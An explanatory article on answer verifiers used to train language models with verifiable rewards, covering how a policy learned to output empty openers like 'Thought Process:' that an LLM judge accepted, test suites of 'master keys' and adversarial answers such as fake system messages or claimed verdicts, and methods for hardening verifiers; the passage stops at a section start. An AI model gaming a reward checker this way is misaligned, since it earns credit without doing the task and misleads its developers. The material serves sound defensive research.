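# Training answer verifiers that do not reward empty or adversarial responses

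## What an answer verifier does and how empty responses came to earn reward

An answer verifier is a program or a language model that decides whether a response matches a reference answer, which its developers hold to be correct. Developers use verifiers to train language models on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems and exam questions. A response that the verifier accepts earns a reward, and training makes such responses more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of training an open language model. *Tulu 3* starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network (the reward model) learns to predict what people prefer, and replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

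*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular and reports that most open reasoning models are now trained this way. The approach is cheap because nobody has to be paid to grade responses by hand. Many researchers also assumed that this kind of reward would be hard to game.

### The training loop

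The language model in training goes by the name of policy. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, say four, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm compares that reward with the rewards of the rest of the group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the comparison yields a number for each response, its advantage:

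advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the verifier accepts one response out of four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the accepted response and lowers the probability of the other three. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, since the calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted response was right.

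The verifier itself is a function of three inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it in this form:

J(question, reference answer, response) → YES or NO

A YES verdict gives a reward of 1, and a NO verdict gives a reward of 0. The policy receives only the question, so the verdict is its only information about the reference answer.

### Rules and models

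The older kind of verifier is rule-based. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such programs, describes how they extract a piece of text from the response, normalise it, and compare it with the reference. For example, the reference answer to "Which acute angle has a tangent of 1?" might be π/4, and a response might end in "45°". A simple rule-based verifier picks out "45°", strips the degree sign, compares 45 with 0.785 and returns NO, although the answer is right. A programmer can add a rule for degrees, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, point out that writing full rule sets takes time and expertise and still leaves gaps. They give 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes" as pairs that such programs can miss.

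A verifier model is a language model that does the same job. Its prompt contains the question, the reference and the response, and it can return YES for "45°" because it has learned from text that 45 degrees and π/4 radians are the same angle. ByteDance used one, called Seed-Verifier, to train the model it presents in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). Seed-Verifier returns YES if the two answers are essentially equivalent and NO otherwise. It was not fully consistent, and might return YES for 2^19 and 524288 on one occasion and NO on the next.

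Verifier models are more useful when questions lack simple numerical answers. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematical questions from real exams had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across many subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. Training on the remaining questions requires a more flexible check than string comparison.

### Counting a verifier's errors

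A verifier makes a false negative error when it rejects a correct response, and a false positive error when it accepts a wrong or empty one. The table shows ten invented responses to the tangent question, with the verdicts that a plausible rule-based verifier and an easily fooled verifier model might give.

| Response ends in | Correct? | Rule-based verifier | Verifier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | yes | YES | YES |
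| x = π/4 | yes | YES | YES |
| 0.25π | yes | YES | YES |
| 45° | yes | NO | YES |
| forty-five degrees | yes | NO | YES |
| π/2 | no | NO | NO |
| π/3 | no | NO | NO |
| 4/π | no | NO | NO |
| Thought process: | no answer | NO | YES |
| : | no answer | NO | YES |

Three measures summarize such a table. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that it accepts. The rule-based verifier accepts three of the five correct responses and none of the five wrong or empty ones, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 60%, and its false positive rate is 0%. The verifier model accepts all five correct responses and two of the wrong or empty ones, so its precision is 71% (5 out of 7), its recall is 100%, and its false positive rate is 40%.

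Real rule-based verifiers show the same lopsided pattern in milder form. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on responses to mathematics questions and found precision above 99% and average recall of 86%. Recall dropped further on responses from stronger models, which solve harder questions and write their answers in more varied ways. Rejecting correct answers hurts training because the policy loses reward for behaviour that should earn it.

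False positives pose a different danger because their rate depends on what the policy writes, and training changes that. The verifier model in the table rejects every wrong number but accepts every response without an answer. If the policy wrote "Thought process:" every time instead of wrong numbers, the same verifier's false positive rate would rise from 40% to 100%.

### The run that collapsed

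Zhao and colleagues discovered this problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection drawn from the web. The verifier was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times as large. For each question, the policy (the model being trained) wrote four responses of up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They updated the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm related to GRPO, using normalised rewards and a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

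During the run, response length dropped sharply, to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from the original model's, rose steeply. Both measures looked quite different in a run that did not collapse.

After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. The whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases. Another 3.00% were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:", with no steps after the colon. The thirteen strings they list cover 99.24% of all outputs, and none of them contains an answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged about 90% of these responses correct.

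Phrases like these are reasoning openers, which introduce a solution without giving one. Openers, blanks, stray symbols and gibberish make up the class of degenerate responses, which contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues coined the name "master key" for an opener or symbol that a verifier accepts on many different questions. The run as a whole is a case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises through verifier errors while the correctness of the responses does not.

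The policy may have learned to stop after an opener because that earned more reward than a real attempt. Language models often begin a solution with an opener, and occasionally a sampled response ends there. If the verifier outputs YES, training makes that response more likely. A real attempt earns reward only when the policy gets the question right. On Su and colleagues' exam questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% in school mathematics and 15.0% across college subjects. If the WebInstructSub questions were about as hard, a real attempt would have earned between 0.15 and 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.9 for the opener. As openers replace real attempts among the four samples, training also has fewer correct solutions to reinforce.

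The penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak to stop this. As Su and colleagues define it, the penalty is a coefficient, set to 0.01, times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the original model. A response that has become 22,000 times as likely therefore receives a penalty of about 0.1, while the normalised rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

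This was one run with one judge, so we can't infer from it how often training ends this way. The judge's weakness is better established. Zhao and colleagues then tested other verifiers with fixed lists of openers and symbols, and found false positives in leading commercial models too, including GPT-4o.

### Why the reference answer did not prevent it

There were good reasons to expect verifiers to do better. A judge with a reference answer only needs to compare the response with it, whereas a judge without one must work out whether the solution is right, which is about as hard as finding its first mistake. Su and colleagues also had evidence that large models make this comparison consistently. They measured agreement between the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was above 0.86 for mathematics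 and above 0.88 for college subjects.

Agreement between two judges cannot reveal a fault that both have, but the larger problem is the choice of test responses. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached a kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts on 500 responses, yet the same model accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer thousands of times. Both results can hold because the 500 responses were a model's attempts to answer the questions, and such a sample contains few or no degenerate responses. In later tests, Zhao and colleagues used a prompt that told general-purpose judges to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, but many still accepted a bare colon. DeepSeek's developers had used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reward that comes from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

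Zhao and colleagues propose that a large judge accepts a colon as equivalent to π/4 because it solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own answer, not with the response. If the two match, it returns YES, even when the response is empty. The idea came from watching Claude 4, which sometimes solved the problem and checked the reference against its own result instead of following the instruction to compare the two answers it had. Zhao and colleagues seldom saw this in other models. They offer it as a hypothesis about models of 32 billion parameters and more. They suspect that small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion, have a different fault and may react to a loose similarity between texts without checking the details.

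Their evidence for self-solving, which they call a partial validation, is that false positives fell steeply when they left the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge could not solve it. On grade-school mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false positives disappeared. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, the same judge still accepted about half of the degenerate responses without seeing the questions, which self-solving cannot explain. It is also hard to explain by self-solving why Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters accepted 82% of master keys on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems a model of that size seldom solves. Self-solving seems to explain the false positives of some large judges on questions they find easy, but it leaves many others unexplained.

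Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade responses strictly against those references. Half of the responses matched the false reference, so random guessing would score 50%. On science questions, when the false reference was picked at random from other answers of the same type, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92.7% to 35.1% and that of GPT-4o from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common error was rejecting a response that plainly matched the false reference. When the false reference was the same as the judge's own answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

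So judges do bring their own answer into what should be a comparison of two given texts. This makes the self-solving account more believable but doesn't confirm it, because Lee and colleagues measured wrongful rejection, not wrongful acceptance, and tested no empty responses. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers, has a prompt that tells the judge to refer only to the reference and not to check the answer by itself. Lee and colleagues found that stronger instructions to GPT-4o reduced the problem but did not remove it, which suggests that instructions will not be enough.

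### Two requirements in conflict

A verifier for RLVR has to accept correct answers in forms nobody anticipated and reject responses that only look like answers. Rules are good at rejecting such responses but bad at recognizing correct answers in unexpected forms. Verifier models recognize more of these answers. Huang and colleagues used them to raise recall from 84% to 92% on Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult mathematics questions, but then saw policies exploit some of them during training. The two requirements may conflict whichever tool is used. To accept "45°" for π/4, a verifier has to supply a conversion missing from the response, and a model that readily fills in one missing step may fill in the whole answer.

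## Measuring how easily a verifier is fooled

A training run had already failed when Zhao and colleagues discovered that their judge accepted "Thought Process:". A developer can find such a fault before training with a test that takes much less compute. The developer takes questions and reference answers from the planned training data, replaces the policy's response with text that contains no correct answer, and counts how often the verifier returns YES. For the question about the angle with a tangent of 1, the verifier would receive the question, the reference answer π/4 and, for example, a colon as the response.

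Nobody has to grade these responses, because they are all wrong by design. The share that the verifier accepts is its false positive rate for that kind of response. Testing it on ten responses to each of 1,000 questions requires 10,000 verdicts, while the collapsed run required 120,000.

The verifier should run as it will in training, with the same prompt, answer extraction method and sampling settings. The results form a grid with a row for each response and a column for each dataset. The developer should report the grid's average and its highest value. The highest value matters more for training, because the policy moves towards whichever response gets the most reward.

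A developer who uses "Yes" as a test response first has to remove the questions for which it is the right answer. A verifier that accepts none of n independent test cases may still have a false-positive rate above zero. The 95% upper limit for that rate is about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 471 cases and 0.06% for 5,000.

### Ten master keys on five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues built their test from ten master keys. Four are symbols (a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon), and six are reasoning openers (two English phrases and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish). They paired every key with every question in five test sets: 6,000 exam questions from many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR), 5,000 open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning, 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 5,000 high-school problems from MATH, and 933 AIME competition problems. This comes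 to about 182,500 verdicts per judge. General-purpose models all received the same prompt, while specialized verifiers received their own prompts. All judges ran at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's output.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst rate | Key and dataset of the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | symbol, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | symbol, AIME |
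| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | opener, GSM8K and AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | opener, GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | opener, Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | opener, MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | symbol, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | opener, AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | opener, GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | symbol, NaturalReasoning |

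Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to check answers. The average in the table gives each dataset equal weight, so the 933 AIME problems count as much as the 6,000 exam questions.

The average false positive rate alone can mislead. General-Verifier's average is 9.7%, much lower than Qwen2.5-72B's, but one symbol and one opener cause nearly all of its false positives. Each of these two keys averages about 45% across the five datasets, while the other eight average less than 1%. A policy needs only one working key to exploit the verifier, so the low rates for the other eight offer little protection.

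The choice of dataset can mislead in the same way. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.7% on the exam questions and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o averaged 21.5% on GSM8K and only 3.6% on AIME. A developer who tested Claude only on exam questions, or GPT-4o only on competition problems, would have missed the higher rate.

### Thirteen types of attack on one dataset

Huang and colleagues tested more kinds of attack, but on a narrower range of questions. They took 471 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, and wrote 13 types of adversarial answers. Two of the types, empty symbols and gibberish, are degenerate responses that a policy had produced in one of their training runs. Most of the others are meant to influence the verdict, for instance by claiming that the answer is correct, imitating a system message, or including a ready-made verdict. None of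 the types is a bare reasoning opener. For each question, they randomly picked one answer of each type, which gives 6,123 trials per verifier.

The most vulnerable judges were small models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 23.7% of the adversarial answers on average, and 77.9% of those that claimed to be correct and added an explanation. General-Verifier accepted 7.7% on average, and 28.5% of the type that fooled it most often. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average. It was fooled most often by answers that imitated a system message, accepting 10.0% of them, and it accepted 0.4% of empty symbols.

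The best results came from xVerify, a family of direct-verdict verifiers, which are models trained to output only a verdict. The version with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.4%, and its worst type reached 1.1%. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's advantage. An adversarial answer can steer the reasoning that a reasoning verifier writes before its verdict, and a direct-verdict verifier skips that step. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a model to ignore superficial features of the text.

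The master-key results suggest that training matters more than the lack of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues told their general-purpose judges to output only YES or NO, which made Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 direct-verdict verifiers, and these two did worst. Reasoning can help or hurt, depending on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues let the judges reason and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the average for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the average for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

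All the judges in both suites date from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers studies up to September 2026, still rely on these figures for empty responses, and results for models released in 2026 seem to be missing. Newer judges may well do better. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 followed false reference answers much more faithfully than GPT-4o, but the experiment included no empty responses. Until someone publishes results on empty responses for 2026 models, developers who use one as a judge will have to test it themselves.

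A low score on a fixed list of attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the list contains only known attacks. Gupta and Joshi report that strings tailored to the judge raised false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They describe this as an upper bound, and more realistic strings produced lower rates.

### Why the same model passes one suite and fails the other

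Qwen2.5-72B has a false positive rate of 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' suite and 1.2% in Huang and colleagues' suite. The mix of attacks can't be the main reason, because the gap remains for empty symbols, which appear in both suites. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model accepted a full stop on 78.6% of MATH problems and a colon on 86.6%, while it accepted empty symbols in 0.4% of Huang and colleagues' trials. However, the two suites used very different prompts.

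| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question included | yes | no |
| Text to judge | whole response, under the label "Solution Process" | short answer, under the label "Extracted Answer" |
| Instruction about bad responses | output NO if unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | reject if not equivalent or nonsensical |
| Output | YES or NO only | reasoning, then a verdict |

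The right-hand column describes the prompt that Huang and colleagues gave to general-purpose judges in their accuracy tests. For the attacks, they write only that they paired each adversarial answer with the original problem and the reference. They probably used the same prompt for the attacks, but this is an inference.

Zhao and colleagues also tested without the question and kept the rest of the prompt almost the same, which helps to separate these differences. The average false positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME, close to what Huang and colleagues found on similar material. When Zhao and colleagues kept the question and added reasoning, the rate on MATH was still 81.0%. The missing question is therefore enough to explain the gap on mathematics. The label may also contribute, since a colon is an implausible "extracted answer" but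 could begin a "solution process". Neither team tested the label separately.

General-Verifier's results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues included the question in its prompt, and so did Huang and colleagues if they kept their usual prompts. Its averages in the two tests were 9.7% and 7.7%, much closer than the two figures for Qwen2.5-72B. The tests use different attacks, so some of this agreement may be luck.

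A false positive rate therefore describes a judge used with a particular prompt. A developer who reads that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 1.2% of adversarial answers may still get a verifier that accepts most empty answers if the prompt includes the question and the whole response.

### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether larger models notice more easily that a response contains no answer, using seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, was fairly low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five datasets.

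The smallest model's low rate is of no use because its agreement with human verdicts was poor, with a kappa of only 0.10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.88, the same as the 72-billion-parameter model, so Zhao and colleagues recommend medium-sized judges. But their evidence comes from one family of models, and even the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of master keys on average. Size made little difference in the Llama 3 family, where both versions accepted more than three quarters of master keys.

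In Huang and colleagues' suite, larger judges were usually harder to fool. On average, the attacks fooled Qwen2.5 judges 6.2% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. Some attack types did not follow this trend. Claims of correctness with an explanation fooled the 32-billion model in 16.6% of trials but never fooled the 14-billion or 72-billion models.

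Both results can be right if the prompts differed as described. A large judge that sees the question may solve it and neglect the response, as Zhao and colleagues suspect. Without the question, it can't do this, and its greater ability helps it compare the texts. If so, a developer has to choose a judge's size and prompt together.

### How low the rate has to be

A false positive rate of zero would be ideal, but developers also need to know what they can tolerate. One way to estimate this is to compare the rewards of two policies. The first is honest: it attempts every question and gets a share p of them right. The verifier accepts its correct answers at the rate R, the recall, and its ordinary wrong answers at the rate F. Its average reward is

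pR + (1 − p)F

The second policy always writes the same master key and earns D, the rate at which the verifier accepts that key. The key pays better than honest work if

p < (D − F) ÷ (R − F)

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, so R = 0.9 and F = 0.02. For Qwen2.5-72B's average of 66.8%, the right-hand side is 0.648 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.74. A policy would have to answer about 74% of the questions correctly before trying to solve them earned more reward on average than submitting the key. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, with the same R and F for every judge.

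| Rate D | Where the rate comes from | Honest work pays better above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | Master-RM-7B, worst | 1% accuracy |
| 9.7% | General-Verifier, average | 9% |
| 14.6% | GPT-4o, average | 14% |
| 53.6% | GPT-4o, worst | 59% |
| 66.8% | Qwen2.5-72B, average | 74% |
| 87.0% | General-Verifier, worst | 97% |
| 90.9% | Qwen2.5-72B, worst | never |

Master-RM-7B is a verifier that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject such responses. In the last row, the verifier accepts the key more often than correct answers, so even a policy that always answered correctly would earn less than one that always wrote the key. The worst rates are more realistic here because the second policy writes one key rather than a random mixture of ten.

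The difference R − F is the extra reward that a correct answer earns over a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi call it J and show that it scales the learning signal when errors are random. Lower recall reduces J and increases the incentive to use the key. If R were 0.7 instead of 0.9, a policy that tries to solve the problems would need about 95% accuracy to match a key that earns 0.668. So a verifier that rejects many correct answers needs a lower false positive rate.

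A developer can also calculate the highest tolerable D from the policy's accuracy. With the same verifier, an honest policy earns 0.15 at 15% accuracy, about the accuracy of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on Su and colleagues' college questions. It earns 0.064 at 5% accuracy and 0.029 at 1%. A rate of 10% could therefore be tolerable on easy questions but dangerous on hard ones, so the test should report results separately for the hardest questions in the training data.

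This compares two finished policies. It doesn't predict whether training would lead from one to the other, since the policy first has to write the key by chance.

### Why an average understates the danger

The calculation treats D as a key's chance of being accepted on every question, but a verifier run at temperature 0 gives the same verdict each time it sees the same question, reference and response. It therefore accepts a key either always or never on a given question. GPT-4o's average of 14.6% means that about one in seven combinations of key and question works every time and the rest never do. Where a key works, it receives a reward of 1, while an honest policy with R = 0.9 would average 0.9 even if all its answers were correct.

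Training compares responses to the same question, so these differences matter. Take a hard question that the policy solves once in twenty attempts, and a group of four responses in which one is a master key and three are real attempts. All three attempts fail with a probability of 0.95³, or 86%. If the verifier accepts the key on this question, the key is then the only response with a reward, and GRPO gives it an advantage of about +1.73. If the verifier rejects the key, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. On hard questions, then, the key gains a lot where it works and loses very little where it fails. (This leaves out the few ordinary wrong answers that the verifier accepts.)

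On easy questions, the real attempts usually succeed, so a key that the verifier rejects has a negative advantage. Training then makes the policy less likely to use the key, provided the data contains enough easy questions and the policy treats easy and hard questions alike. But the policy's response depends on the question, so it could in principle learn to use the key only on some kinds of question. An average over all questions would hide this opportunity.

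It would therefore be useful to also report the share of questions on which at least one key works. This share can't be lower than the success rate of the most effective single key, and it will be higher if different keys work on different questions. The developer can compute it from the verdicts already collected.

### What accuracy benchmarks miss

Developers often choose a verifier by its accuracy on a benchmark. *VerifyBench*, a carefully built one, collected questions from 41 sources, had 22 language models answer them, and had at least two people judge each selected response. Its 1,000 questions are split equally among numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and text answers, and each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response.

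Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on this benchmark when Zhao and colleagues ran it and 92.35% when its creators did. The 94.3% score means 114 errors on 2,000 responses, so the judge accepted at most 114 of the 1,000 wrong responses, or 11.4%. But the same judge accepted 66.8% of master keys.

The benchmark doesn't expose the weakness because its wrong responses are real attempts, as are those in Zhao and colleagues' comparison with human verdicts. If 20 of the 2,000 responses had been empty, accepting all 20 would have lowered a judge's score by only one percentage point.

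Ranking judges by benchmark score does not rank them by how hard they are to fool. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 92.5% on *VerifyBench* and accepted 80.6% of master keys, while GPT-4o scored 94.15% and accepted 14.6%. General-Verifier had a lower average false positive rate than either, but scored only 67.65%. In Huang and colleagues' work, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for verification raised its precision and recall, but also raised the average attack success rate from 12.3% to 18.8%.

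VerifyBench-Hard, a harder benchmark of the same kind, doesn't solve the problem. It starts from about 1.45 million responses, each graded by five strong judges, and includes only cases in which two judges disagreed with the other three. After human checks, 291 correct and 709 wrong responses remained. On this benchmark, larger models were more likely to accept the wrong responses. But the selection excludes every response on which all five judges agreed, so an empty response that fooled all of them could not have been included.

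*VerifyBench* reports evidence that a verifier's accuracy matters in training. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics with five different verifiers, those with higher benchmark scores led to larger improvements, and some weak ones made the policy worse. This is plausible for runs in which the policy never finds a response that reliably fools the verifier, because the verifier's ordinary errors then determine the quality of the reward. However, Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a verifier that had done well in accuracy tests. Developers need to measure both accuracy and how easily a verifier is fooled, because a high score in one doesn't make up for a bad result in the other.

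### Fuzzing rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier's code can contain errors that a policy could exploit, even though the verifier won't solve the question itself or mistake an opener for a solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a real configuration that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Programmers often look for such errors by fuzzing, or running a program on many systematically altered inputs. Ray (2026) applied this method to verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*.

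Ray starts with simple tasks that have known answers and alters the responses by category. Some alterations leave the answer correct, such as writing it as an equivalent fraction. Others make it wrong, such as stating two contradictory answers. The program runs a permissive verifier and a strict one on each response and saves both verdicts. If the permissive verifier accepts a wrong response that the strict one rejects, the programmer has found a candidate for repair.

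The mathematics verifier in these experiments had a deliberate mistake that made it accept any response whose first number was correct. For the question "What is 17 + 25?", it would accept "42 looks right, but the final answer is 41". Over ten runs, each with 120 wrong and 80 correct responses, it accepted 83.2% of the wrong ones, while the strict version accepted none. Ray planted similar mistakes in verifiers for tool calls in JSON, a structured text format, and for short programs. These accepted 86.9% and 55.7% of wrong responses, respectively. The rates don't measure how common such mistakes are in real verifiers.

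A programmer can learn more by adding repairs to a verifier one at a time than by looking only at total false positives, because this shows which rules are worth keeping. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the mathematics verifier's false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers then removed none of the remaining 28, and stricter comparison of numbers removed all of them. In 94 of 100 trials, two tries from a fixed collection of response templates were enough to find a false positive.

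Ray also ran three existing tools on such cases. Math-verify, a widely used checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right value in running text without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires. A checker based on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, accepted none of the 60. Jsonschema, which checks the structure of JSON data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls.

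The perfect result for jsonschema is worthless because it failed to parse any of the 80 inputs. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false positive rate with the acceptance rate (the share of all responses that the verifier accepts) and the coverage (the share that it manages to parse). Both were zero for jsonschema, which shows that it judged nothing. Ray also advises giving counts alongside percentages and writing "N/A" where a rate has no cases to count. For example, the jsonschema test contained no correct responses, so a false negative rate of 0% would have been misleading. After each repair, the programmer should rerun the verifier on alterations that were not used to find the mistake.

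The same advice applies to verifier models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest false positive rate of its family, and only its poor agreement with human verdicts showed that it was a weak verifier. A judge can also fail to produce a readable verdict, and counting such failures as rejections makes the false positive rate look lower than it is. Zhao and colleagues reported these failures separately and found them only in General-Verifier, at a rate of 0.2%.

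Ray trained no language model, and the finding that the strict verifiers had no false positives applies only to the cases that the fuzzer generated. The comparison of math-verify with the stricter SymPy checker also does not settle how often strictness leads to rejecting correct answers. Both accepted all 40 correct responses in the test, but the SymPy checker's coverage was 76%, against 90% for math-verify, so it could deny deserved rewards to a policy that writes its answers in more varied forms.

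## Training a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent

A developer who wants a verifier to accept "45°" for π/4 can write more rules or fine-tune a language model on examples of equivalent and non-equivalent answers. Each example contains a question, its reference answer, a response, and a YES or NO label for whether the response matches the reference. The developer collects questions with reference answers, samples responses from one or more models, and has people or a stronger model label them. The developer then decides how much of each response the verifier will see, fine-tunes it, and compares its verdicts with human labels on new responses.

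For a direct-verdict verifier, which outputs only YES or NO, fine-tuning lowers the average of this loss over all examples:

loss = −log P(label | question, reference answer, response)

The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the verifier gives to the label. If the label for "45°" is YES, the loss is 1.61 when the verifier gives YES a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. The calculation is the same whether the label is right or wrong, so labeling errors limit how accurate the verifier can become. A reasoning verifier trains on longer texts, each with an argument followed by a verdict, and most of its loss comes from the words of the argument.

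### The 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM

Su and colleagues wanted a small verifier because a verifier has to judge every response in a training run. Small models were worse at this without fine-tuning. A policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as its verifier reached 62.7% on school mathematics, compared with 58.8% for one trained with a 7-billion-parameter verifier.

They took their questions from two Chinese collections, which GPT-4o-mini translated into English. One contains 773,000 school mathematics problems from educational websites. The other, ExamQA, contains 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions from at least 48 subjects. They deleted the wrong options from the ExamQA questions, leaving only the question and the correct answer. The mathematics reference answers are long, averaging 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, because many include explanations or answer several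 sub-questions.

To get the responses, they drew 20,000 questions from each collection and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with reinforcement learning. The 7B model wrote four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B judged each one to set the reward. Saving every response with its verdict produced 40,000 × 4 = 160,000 labelled examples. This required no extra labelling, because the verdicts were already used as rewards in training.

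All the responses came from one policy, which changed during the run. Su and colleagues expected the changing quality and formatting of its responses to make the verifier more robust. Some later evidence supports collecting data this way. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that judges trained on-policy, on responses from the model they would later reward, gave better results than judges trained off-policy and judges that were only prompted, including the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. However, these judges compared several responses with each other, which is a different task from checking one response against a reference.

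The verifier receives the question, the reference and only the last non-empty line of the response. If a response works through the tangent question and ends with the line "So the angle is 45°.", the verifier receives only that line from the response. This keeps the input short and excludes any misleading text earlier in the response. But a correct response can fail if it adds a closing remark on a new line after the answer.

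Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 160,000 examples. The result is the verifier that Zhao and colleagues call Multi-sub RM. In new training runs that used the REINFORCE algorithm and different questions, policies reached these accuracies:

| Verifier used in training | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 57.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the teacher) | 62.7% | 26.6% |
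| Multi-sub RM | 62.5% | 27.3% |

Multi-sub RM did about as well as a teacher ten times its size. Its lead over the rule-based verifier is less informative, because that verifier only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response. A better rule-based verifier would probably have narrowed the gap.

Qwen2.5-72B, the teacher, also graded the final tests, so any response it wrongly accepted would have counted as correct in the reported accuracies. A collapse into reasoning openers is still unlikely, because Qwen2.5-72B marks such openers correct on more than half of the exam questions, and even the best policy, trained on 100,000 questions, scored only 35.0% on the college subjects.

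### Using the verifier's confidence as the reward

Su and colleagues tried using a direct-verdict verifier's probability of YES as the reward. A response that the verifier rated 70% likely to match then earned 0.7 instead of 1. On college subjects, this raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with REINFORCE but made almost no difference with REINFORCE++ (29.0% against 29.1%). In mathematics, where the verifier was probably more certain, the two kinds of reward gave similar results.

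Using the verifier's probability of YES as the reward has a risk that a binary reward avoids. Suppose that three wrong answers each have a 1% probability of YES and a response containing only an opener has a 20% probability. A binary verifier rejects all four, and the policy learns nothing from them. With probabilities, GRPO gives the opener an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only accepted response, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A developer who uses probabilities should therefore measure how much probability the verifier gives to degenerate responses, even if its verdict is always NO.

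### What a teacher's labels pass on

Zhao and colleagues later compared Multi-sub RM with human labels, which is a better check than agreement with another model. The table shows agreement with people on 500 responses (Cohen's kappa) and accuracy on the two *VerifyBench* benchmarks.

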